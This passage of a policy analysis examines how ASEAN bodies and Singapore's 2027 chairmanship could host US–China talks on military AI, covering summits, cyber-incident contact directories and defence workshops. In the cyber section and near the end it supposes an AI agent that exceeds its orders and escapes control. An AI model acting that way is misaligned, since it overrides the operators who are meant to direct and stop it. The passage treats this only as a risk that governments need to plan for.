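It is less clear who represented the United States this time, though Marco Rubio, the current secretary of state, is the obvious candidate. Карымова (2026), in *Сергей Лавров прибыл в Манилу на Восточноазиатский саммит*, reported beforehand that Rubio would accompany Trump to the ASEAN events and the East Asia Summit, and Rubio was sitting beside Trump that evening. But if the two men flew in together, Rubio also missed the summit, and a more junior official must have spoken for the United States.

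It is also unclear who represented China at the East Asia Summit. Jiji Press, in *Philippine Calls for Stronger Cooperation at East Asia Summit* (2026), noted that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents were all absent. Xi's absence was routine, because China normally sends its premier, and Premier Li Qiang was in Manila that week. However, EconoTimes' *Trump and Li to Attend Separate ASEAN Meetings in Manila* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had announced only that Li would attend the China–ASEAN summit on 15 and 16 November. He spoke there on the 16th, according to Interaksyon's *Chinese premier lauds 'extraordinary' ties with ASEAN ahead of Trump visit* (2026). None of these articles reports that he attended the East Asia Summit the next day. He may have stayed for it, but his published programme does not indicate that he did.

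Li's attendance would have mattered less for military AI than it seems, because the premier runs China's government but does not command its armed forces. Xi commands them as chairman of the Central Military Commission, on which Li does not sit. The summit therefore has less authority over military AI than its rank suggests, since even when both countries send their usual leaders, the American commander-in-chief meets a Chinese premier who cannot give the military orders.

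### Two hours, nineteen delegations

The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, chaired the summit and gave it two themes, online fraud and "stability and renewal" in a changing strategic environment, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *Hội nghị Cấp cao Đông Á lần thứ 21* (2026). The Japanese summary records discussion of the Strait of Hormuz, Ukraine, the South China Sea, Taiwan, North Korea and Myanmar, but not of AI. Russia's foreign ministry listed six priorities, which also don't include AI: energy, finance, emergency response, health, education and regional links (Sputnik Việt Nam's *Người phát ngôn Bộ Ngoại giao Nga mô tả điều gì đã* (2026)).

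Nineteen delegations sharing two hours get about six minutes each. A leader who has to cover Hormuz, Ukraine and Taiwan in that time is unlikely to spend two minutes on what a drone should do when it loses its control link.

The leaders adopted a declaration on the summit's role and a statement on online fraud. 日本時事新聞 described both in some detail but did not mention AI in either. In the declaration, the leaders promised to protect undersea cables and uphold freedom of navigation, but they did not name any disputes, although they had discussed several earlier that afternoon, including Taiwan.

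That difference between the discussion and the text is useful to anyone who wants to raise military AI. A sentence in the declaration needs everyone's consent, but leaders can use those six minutes as they like. Singapore's prime minister, for example, could ask the American and Chinese delegations what their governments would do if an AI system caused a clash at sea. The delegations would not have to answer, but they would have to report the question to their governments.

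AI did come up in Manila that evening, at a meeting of the Quad, which does not include China. Trump said the group would launch a programme to speed up AI development, and announced more than $85 million to give countries across the Indo-Pacific access to AI systems they can trust. 이 and colleagues interpreted the meeting as aimed at China, though without naming it. Two days later, Trump discussed human involvement in military decisions with Xi in Shenzhen. The United States thus raised AI competition in a small group and the dangers of military AI in a private meeting, but raised neither at the East Asia Summit, which includes both powers.

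### What a leaders' statement can set in motion

The best argument for the East Asia Summit is that its leaders can assign work to their officials. In October 2025, the leaders adopted a statement on helping communities prepare for disasters. On 10 July 2026, the Philippines and Australia held a discussion and a scenario exercise in Bandung, Indonesia, on how to carry it out. According to ASEAN, ambassadors and experts from the summit's countries took part.

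An exercise on military AI could follow the same steps. For example, an armed drone might come down on a disputed reef, and its owner might say the software chose the route. The players would be diplomats, who would decide, as in a real crisis, what to say in public, whom to telephone and whether to believe the answer. The exercise would test the decisions that turn an accident into a crisis, which governments usually make, but it would teach officers little about how drones behave.

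The summit has already held two workshops of a kind that would suit military AI. Malaysia and Australia hosted the first, for officials and academics, in Jakarta in December 2024. It covered how ASEAN's forums can prevent conflicts and manage crises. The second, in Port Dickson, Malaysia, in September 2025, was for officials, who discussed specific recommendations. The summit's leaders welcomed both workshops that October. In July 2026 the foreign ministers mentioned neither and did not announce a third. Australia or Malaysia could revive the series with a session on AI without creating a new institution.

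Drafting the leaders' texts also brings American and Chinese diplomats into some regular contact, because ambassadors from the nineteen countries meet in Jakarta during the year to negotiate the wording line by line. The two sides could start on AI there with routine but necessary work, such as establishing whether both governments mean the same thing by "human control".

The fraud statement is a good indication of what the governments can agree on. They encouraged their investigators, financial regulators and telecoms authorities to share information, and encouraged joint investigations where needed. They also promised to work together to close scam centres and to trace and freeze the proceeds. The statement is unusually practical for a text that the United States, China and Russia all accepted.

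Criminal use of AI is an easy subject for the summit, as it is in Bessent's plans for the US–China dialogue. The ministers had already noted in July that scam networks use AI, so the summit's first text devoted to AI security may well concern criminals too. Officials who learn to trace criminals' AI agents would be better at tracing other AI agents. Such a text would therefore be useful, although it would not oblige the United States or China to say anything about their armed forces.

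### Eighteen meetings and one on ferries

The ARF works more through meetings of officials than through texts. In the July statement, ASEAN listed eighteen meetings and activities held since the previous summer. None has military AI in its title, though officials may have briefly discussed it in some of them.

The United States co-chaired four of the eighteen: two on terrorism, one on maritime security, and a training course on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. China co-chaired one, a course on ferry safety that it held with Cambodia in Jiangmen. The two countries did not co-chair any together. Any ARF participant can attend a meeting chaired by another, so their officials may still have met. But co-chairs plan the agenda, invite the speakers and write the report, and the two governments have not recently had to do any of that with each other in this forum.

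The most encouraging item on the list is a workshop on peace and security in outer space, which the Philippines, Singapore and Australia held in Makati in November 2025. It suggests that the ARF could also hold a workshop on military AI, because the two subjects pose similar difficulties. The same satellite can serve farmers and missile crews, outsiders cannot easily tell what it is for, and the United States and China suspect each other's intentions.

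South Korea, which helped start the REAIM summits, would be a natural sponsor. In 2026–27, it and Singapore also co-chair the support group that considers such proposals.

The workshop's sponsors would have to cite an action line from the Manila Plan of Action, the ARF's new ten-year plan, because the ministers now require this of every proposal. The ministers' July statement refers to the plan repeatedly but does not link it to AI. They also told the co-chairs to revise the forum's older work plans to match the new one, so a government could propose a line on AI in any of the plans for cyber security, maritime security and non-proliferation.

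The ARF's timetable would also help. In April 2026 its non-proliferation officials met in Manila on the 13th and 14th, and its cyber officials met there on the 15th and 16th. Few governments have one person who understands both nuclear warning systems and computer intrusions, but many had sent someone for each to Manila that week, so a joint half-day session on AI would have cost almost nothing.

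Follow-up is a weakness. In July the ministers complained that the co-chairs of many meetings had not finished their summary reports, and gave them until 1 December to submit them. These records matter because if an American and a Chinese official managed to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and nobody wrote it down, their successors would have to start again.

Participants rate the results more favourably. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) judged in August that the ARF had made some progress on building confidence and preventing conflict. The ministry was reviewing its own diplomacy, though, so its assessment is not neutral.

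The seniority of attendees may be falling as well. On the day of the July meetings, Vice Foreign Minister Hua Chunying represented China at ASEAN's separate session with China, Japan and South Korea, according to Bernama's *Japan Pledges Cooperation With ASEAN, China, South Korea On Energy, Scams* (2026). She may also have represented China at the ARF and EAS ministers' meetings.

### Contact points for cyber incidents

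The ARF has a study group on reducing the risk that a cyber incident leads to conflict. It met for the sixteenth time in April 2026. In a 2015 work plan, the ARF's governments suggested that each of them name a senior contact who could discuss a serious incident with the others as it happened. Australia and Malaysia later led work on a directory of such contacts.

Suppose engineers at a Thai power company find an intruder in the system that controls their substations, and the traffic comes from servers in China. Without a directory of contacts, the Thai foreign ministry might call the Chinese embassy, where a duty officer would promise to pass the message on. A directory lets a Thai official call a named person in Beijing whose job includes such incidents and who expects these calls. That person may know nothing about the intrusion, or may lie about it, but the Thai government can still ask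 before accusing anyone, and the Chinese government can investigate before it has to defend itself.

An AI agent would strain this arrangement further. It can move through a network in minutes, so a contact who answers only in office hours would be little help. If the agent has exceeded its orders, the caller would also need to know whether the other government controls it, can stop it, and would object if the victim disabled the server it runs on. The last question is the most delicate, because a government that finds its server under attack might not realise that the victim is trying to stop the agent.

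The contact also has to be able to reach the operators. If a military unit is running the agent, a foreign ministry official probably cannot switch it off and may not know that it exists. Responding to an incident involving military AI would therefore require both this directory and the ADMM-Plus cyber group's, since a diplomat would be needed to explain what is happening and an officer to stop it.

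There is little evidence of how much governments use the ARF's directory of contacts. In July 2026 the ministers welcomed the study group's new work on confidence-building but did not mention the directory. A government that had used it successfully would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public examples does not prove that it goes unused. Officials also continue to prepare for incidents. Three of the eighteen activities were cyber workshops, and in one of them, two days before the ministers met, Singapore and the European Union covered how to manage incidents at critical infrastructure. Neither the United States nor China co-chaired any of the three.

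The United States and Russia provide a better-documented case. In 2013 they agreed to use the secure link between their nuclear risk centres for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but the dispute continued. This is roughly what one should expect from a contact line, which can deliver a warning and prevent the other side from claiming it never received one, but can't make that side cooperate.

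The ARF's directory also overlaps with a worldwide one that the United Nations opened in May 2024. The regional version is still worth keeping if the people listed in it meet regularly and get to know one another. In Manila, Trump offered ASEAN's leaders a simpler way to make contact, telling them to call Rubio if they had a problem and to call him if Rubio did not answer.

### Diplomats without officers

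Foreign ministries have expertise in arms control that defence forums often lack. Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of China's foreign ministry led the two delegations at the US–China nuclear talks in November 2023. Diplomats like these know how to define a weapon, how to word a promise so that both sides understand it the same way, and how a government might check that the other has kept it. Talks on military AI require all of these skills, and the loosely worded Shenzhen understanding would have benefited from them.

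Since Britain's admission in July 2026, the ARF has included seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, among them India, Pakistan and North Korea. France is represented only through the European Union, and Israel does not take part. Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima principle, and few regional meetings bring so many of them together.

A joint text would be very hard to agree on. Washington would not want to appear beside North Korea as a fellow nuclear power, and the ARF's ministers regularly condemn Pyongyang's weapons. But at the non-proliferation meeting, each government could explain its own policy on who may order a launch without asking the others to endorse it.

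Governments could do the same in writing. The ARF publishes an Annual Security Outlook, in which participants set out their own views of regional security. The United States and China could each add two pages explaining which military decisions they reserve for people. Neither would have to approve the other's text. The pages would probably repeat existing policy in careful language, but readers would notice if one government explained how it applied that policy to automatic ship defences and the other did not.

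Too few military officers take part in either forum. A foreign minister can promise that humans will stay in control of a weapon without knowing that it fires too quickly for anyone to intervene. The ARF held two video meetings for defence officials in 2026, but the format gave them no chance to speak privately with a counterpart.

The ARF held a third meeting in person, for the heads of defence universities and colleges, in Phnom Penh in November 2025. It deserves more attention because officers from China's National Defense University led the Chinese delegation to the last two Shangri-La Dialogues. These institutions train the officers who will have to decide whether to trust a machine's advice. American and Chinese commandants could compare how they teach officers to question that advice, and they would not have to reveal anything about a weapon. The commandants could not commit their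 governments to anything, however, and China may be unenthusiastic about the next meeting because the Philippines and Canada are co-chairing it.

The quickest way to improve communication during incidents would be to combine the lists of diplomatic and military contacts. Indonesia, Canada and India, which co-chair the ARF's cyber meeting until 2029, could ask each government to list a military contact alongside its diplomatic one, then call both numbers one night to check who answers.

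## Singapore's turn in the chair in 2027

Singapore takes the ASEAN chair on 1 January 2027 and will preside over the defence ministers' meetings, the East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum. It also hosts the Shangri-La Dialogue, although the IISS will still set its programme. Singapore has had its own principles for military AI since 2021, but the AI plans it has described for its year as chair are civilian. It will also have to handle an American proposal for defence cooperation with ASEAN and a Chinese programme of cooperation on AI, neither of which would bring American and Chinese officers together.

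### What a chair can do

A chair has little formal power, but it has some influence because its officials send the invitations, choose the dates, prepare the first drafts and propose the agenda.

Under the ADMM-Plus's founding paper (ASEAN 2007), ASEAN members decide by consensus which outside countries belong to the forum, so Singapore cannot decide alone. The chair receives applications and consults the other members. But the chair's officials decide when to send the yearly letters and how to word them, which is what China complained about before Cebu.

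China's Communist Party is due to hold its five-yearly congress in autumn 2027, the season when the ADMM-Plus usually meets. If the two overlap, China's defence minister would probably miss the meeting in Singapore. Cambodia held the 2022 meeting a month after the previous congress, and Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, attended.

The chair can also issue its own statement on a meeting if the governments cannot agree on a joint one, as Malaysia did in 2015. Singapore could use such a statement to record that several ministers had raised the behaviour of uncrewed vessels. It would not commit any government to action, but officials could cite it when proposing work on the subject the following year.

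If the American and Chinese ministers agree to meet, someone will have to provide a secure room and keep photographers out. ASEAN's charter asks the chair to offer its "good offices" in a crisis, which can mean anything from carrying messages to providing a venue. Singapore has hosted sensitive meetings before, including the first between the leaders of China and Taiwan since 1949, in 2015, and the first between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, in 2018.

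The founding paper also allows special or emergency meetings of the ADMM-Plus. If an American and a Chinese drone collided in March, Singapore could propose one that month instead of waiting for the autumn meeting, though it could not make anyone attend.

### How an item on military AI would reach the ministers

Suppose Singapore wanted the ADMM-Plus ministers to promise, in a short joint statement, that their navies would apply the existing rules for encounters at sea to uncrewed vessels. Its officials would start by writing a concept paper explaining the statement's purpose and proposed wording. The paper would then go through two sets of committees, first with ASEAN's members alone and then with the partners.

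| Stage | Governments present | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper | Singapore and any co-sponsors | Singapore |
| ASEAN working group of defence officials | 11 | Any ASEAN member |
| ASEAN senior officials | 11 | Any ASEAN member |
| ASEAN defence ministers (ADMM) | 11 | Any ASEAN member |
| Working group and senior officials, with the partners | 19 | Any government, including the United States and China |
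| ADMM-Plus ministers | 19 | Any government, including the United States and China |

An official who wants to stop the paper can stall it without opposing it, by saying that the ministry at home needs more time. These committees meet only a few times a year, so two such requests could delay the paper past the end of Singapore's term.

Agendas from 2016 show how ASEAN divides work between the ASEAN-only working group and the partners' working group. The Lao Ministry of Defence's agenda for the ASEAN-only group lists the Philippine paper on a cyber security group under new initiatives, and requests from Japan, the United States and Russia for informal meetings with ASEAN's ministers under "other matters". The ministry's *Provisional Agenda* (2016) for the partners' group, which met in Luang Prabang that February, puts progress reports from the existing Experts' Working Groups immediately after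 the adoption of the agenda.

ASEAN's ministers can adopt some proposals without the partners' formal approval. They adopted nine of the ten most recent papers in ASEAN's *ADMM-Plus Concept Papers* (2012) at their own meetings, including those that set up the mine clearance and cyber security groups. They could create a working group on military AI in the same way, but it would achieve little for US–China talks if either country declined to send anyone.

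How long a proposal takes depends on what governments would have to do. The cyber group took about six months, but ASEAN's secure communications system took more than five years, from the ministers' approval in May 2014 to its extension to the partners in July 2019. According to ASEAN's 2019 paper, the system's users have to install equipment, staff it day and night and be able to detect an impostor. A statement on uncrewed vessels could be agreed as quickly as the cyber group was, but a new line for AI incidents would probably take years.

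A Singaporean paper would have to be ready by about February, when the officials' meetings usually begin. It would be easier for Singapore to press the next co-chairs of the Experts' Working Groups for an AI exercise, since they will be writing their plans while Singapore is in the chair and the ministers would not have to be asked for a new text.

### What Singapore has said and done

In a submission to the United Nations under the December 2024 resolution on military AI, Singapore explained the four principles it announced in 2021. The first is that military AI should be responsible, meaning each system has a defined purpose and its developers and users are accountable for the results. It should also be reliable, and tested as much as its purpose requires. It should be robust against hackers and attempts to fool it, and its designers should document their work so that others can understand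 how it behaves. Finally, it should be safe for the people and equipment around it.

Under these principles, a navy with an uncrewed patrol boat would decide what the boat is for, test it in realistic conditions, and protect its cameras from tampering. The navy would not have to have a person approve an attack, or tell another country's captain what the boat might do. The principles are mostly rules for engineers, and a competent small state can follow them by itself. But whether two navies have an accident depends on what each knows about the other's boats.

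Singapore's defence minister told the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI that even well-meaning countries would struggle to make AI safe without a global consensus (Ng, 2024, *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). Singapore co-hosted the summit and, earlier that year, a consultation for Asia that contributed to the summit's blueprint for action. Chile, Türkiye and Kenya co-hosted similar consultations in other regions.

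Singapore has endorsed the call to action from The Hague, the American political declaration and the Seoul blueprint, while China has endorsed only the call to action. In its UN submission, Singapore also favoured a UN open-ended working group on military AI, which any member state could join and in which technologists, military planners and lawyers would take part. Its support for such a group suggests that it does not expect ASEAN to do this work alone.

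Singapore also has technical specialists. Its armed forces opened an AI centre in 2024, and its defence technology agency is developing ways to test autonomous systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. Singapore launched the ASEAN defence ministries' cyber security centre in 2023, according to BritCham Singapore's *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries*. Smaller ASEAN defence ministries could therefore turn to Singapore for technical advice instead of Washington or Beijing.

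The plans for 2027 are less encouraging. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wants to make it easier to move data across borders, help smaller firms and bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together. When Prime Minister Lawrence Wong accepted the chair in Manila on 17 November, he described AI and cleaner energy as opportunities. *Deeper integration, wider partnerships as Singapore takes ASEAN helm in 2027* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports no mention of AI's military use.

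The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to the subject when he warned of the risks from increasingly autonomous AI agents (CNA, *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair*, 2026). Singapore's foreign ministry will run the ASEAN Regional Forum in 2027 and could naturally follow up the warning through the forum's contacts for cyber incidents.

Singapore may also prefer to work outside ASEAN. In Cebu, Chan Chun Sing called for "an overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties" (AsiaOne). His model is GUIDE, the seventeen-country text on seabed cables. According to RSIS (2026), it grew out of conversations at the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue, and the governments launched it a year later. Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand are the five ASEAN members among the seventeen (w.media, *Hormuz blockade inspires launch of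 17-nation underwater defence pact*, 2026).

If similar conversations about military AI began in 2027, they might produce a text in 2028, when Thailand is due to hold the chair. As with GUIDE, the United States and China might not take part.

### The American defence framework

At the ASEAN defence ministers' meeting in Cebu on 28 October 2026, Pete Hegseth proposed a US-ASEAN defence cooperation framework to improve maritime surveillance in the region and bring closer coordination between navies (CNA, *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit*, 2026). Washington had not published any details by early November. Singapore's defence ministry said it "looks forward to facilitating" the proposal (Cepeda, *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, 2026). ASEAN and the United States will mark fifty years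 of relations in 2027, which gives both sides a reason to finish the framework that year.

The Philippines is the keenest on the framework. Gilberto Teodoro told the other ministers that peace in the region required a "robust US presence". Malaysia's Mohamed Khaled Nordin also looked forward to the framework, but added that his country's approach had "never been about choosing sides". Thailand called it a positive step, provided it complements ASEAN's existing forums and does not deepen divisions or worsen the rivalry between the powers. Indonesia has not publicly responded, although in Cebu its deputy minister stressed ASEAN's unity.

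Outside analysts expect the framework to be fairly modest. Gregory Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Cepeda that it would probably "knit together" existing American training programmes and arms sales. Poling thought the region's governments wanted Hegseth to reassure them that the United States would stay. Aries Arugay, a political scientist at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, thought the framework could "bind the US towards the region" if Washington provided the money and followed through.

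When ASEAN's defence ministers designed the ADMM-Plus in 2010, they considered but rejected separate meetings with each partner. In the paper they approved, ASEAN warned that such meetings would lead to a "proliferation of meetings with separate agendas" and make the process less transparent. The ministers have since met informally with individual partners, and ASEAN has held exercises at sea with China, India, Russia and the United States. Singapore's ministry told Cepeda that such activities complement the ADMM-Plus.

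That is true of most of them, but the 2010 warning still applies to military AI. Suppose the framework supplies Malaysia with American patrol drones that use AI to pick out suspicious ships. American and Malaysian officers would agree on how close a drone may fly to a foreign warship and what it does if it loses contact with its operator. A Chinese captain would learn these rules only by encountering one of the drones. The captain might also assume that an American was controlling it, which could turn an incident with Malaysia into one with the United States.

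Training crews to use such drones is a reasonable subject for the framework. Rules for how the drones behave near other navies belong in the ADMM-Plus, where Chinese officers could at least hear them and object. Singapore is well placed to suggest this division because it will help draft the framework and will chair the ADMM-Plus, though the Pentagon may be reluctant to explain its drones to China.

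### The Chinese year of AI

On 16 November 2026, ASEAN's leaders and Premier Li Qiang designated 2027 the China–ASEAN Year of AI Cooperation. Xinhua's *李强出席第29次中国－东盟领导人会议* (2026) reports Li's remarks under three headings: security, regional development and public welfare. Li put the AI year under development, together with supply chains, railways and a new meeting of energy ministers. Under security, he discussed settling disputes through dialogue, opposing outside interference and finishing the code of conduct for the South China Sea. ASEAN's leaders likewise mentioned AI in a list that included trade, clean energy and cross-border crime.

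Xinhua's account does not connect the year with defence. That is unsurprising for an agreement with China's premier, who does not command its armed forces, and with ASEAN leaders who are mainly interested in growth.

It could still affect defence indirectly, through the choice of suppliers. Ng Chee Khern, a former Singaporean air force and intelligence chief who now heads the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, points out in *What ASEAN can and cannot do for Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) that ASEAN's members are already making different choices. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, while several others have joined the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated.

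The software that sorts cargo in a port and the software that monitors the sea outside it may run on the same models and servers. If a country buys both from China, the United States may hesitate to share naval data with it, and China may likewise hesitate to share data with a country that buys from the United States. The choice of supplier would also affect any common safety standard, because governments tend to resist a standard that their main supplier cannot meet.

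The AI year could be useful if China and ASEAN used it to discuss what a government should tell its neighbours when an AI agent escapes control. Officials who had agreed on that for a civilian agent would find it easier to agree on the same question for a military one. But the United States would not be part of the discussion, and the American framework for defence does not include China. The ADMM-Plus includes both countries, so Singapore would do well to reserve some of its officials' time for that forum.

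### Could Singapore bring Beijing's minister back?

Singapore has clear advantages over the Philippines as a chair. It has no territorial dispute with China, and Beijing has worked with it on defence for years. In 2023 the two countries agreed to set up a secure telephone link between their defence ministries. When Singapore last chaired the ADMM-Plus, in October 2018, China's defence minister attended and met his US counterpart, James Mattis. The same month, Singapore's navy helped run the first naval exercise between ASEAN and China, and ASEAN held one with the United States a year later.

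China also needs Singapore's help to finish the South China Sea code of conduct. Negotiators had settled about 80 per cent of it by mid-November 2026 but missed that year's deadline, according to Loh (2026) in *Singapore's 2027 Asean chairmanship could test the balance of power in Asia*. As chair, Singapore will have to broker the rest between Beijing and four ASEAN members. This gives China a reason to stay on good terms with Singapore, but the talks will also take up much of Singapore's attention and give Beijing a way to put pressure on it.

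Ng Chee Khern argues more generally that consensus prevents either great power from shutting the other out of ASEAN's forums, because some members would always object, and that neither power would accept ASEAN as convenor if it worked only with the other. Balakrishnan said in late November that ASEAN must stay open to all the major powers (CNA's *ASEAN unity, deeper integration key measures of successful 2027 chairmanship* (2026)). Beijing would find it awkward to stay away from meetings led by a chair that keeps saying this.

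The case against Singapore is that it is much closer to the American armed forces than to China's. American ships and aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement that runs until 2035, and the two governments signed broader defence agreements in 2005 and 2015. Collin Koh told Cepeda that this relationship puts the incoming chair in a sensitive position, and the new framework will make it more visible.

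Singapore's closest partnerships on military AI are also with Western countries. MINDEF (2025) names the United States and France as partners. In July 2024, Singapore and the Pentagon signed a statement of intent on data, analytics and AI, under which they share methods and work on responsible use. The Pentagon said this would "strengthen interoperability", the ability of two forces to operate together, according to Bernama. Singapore also supports the AI Partnership for Defence, a US-led group.

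These ties probably would not keep China's minister away. Most of them are old, and Beijing has punished Singapore over defence before and then moved on. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan and held them for about two months. Less than two years later, Wei Fenghe went to Singapore for the ADMM-Plus. If Singapore avoids the dates of the Party congress and sends its letter early, China will probably send someone far more senior than an embassy attaché, quite possibly the minister.

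Singapore's ties with the United States are a greater obstacle to what China and the United States could say to each other about AI. A Chinese officer in a Singapore-run exercise might reasonably wonder whether a description of how Chinese drones handle a lost signal would reach the Pentagon. An officer with that concern could say too little for the Americans to learn much.

Singapore could reduce this suspicion by providing the venue and the engineers while another ASEAN member, such as Indonesia, ran the session and kept the records. Singapore's ministry would have to give up some of the credit. It would also need to make the offer early in 2027, while the working groups' co-chairs are still writing their plans.
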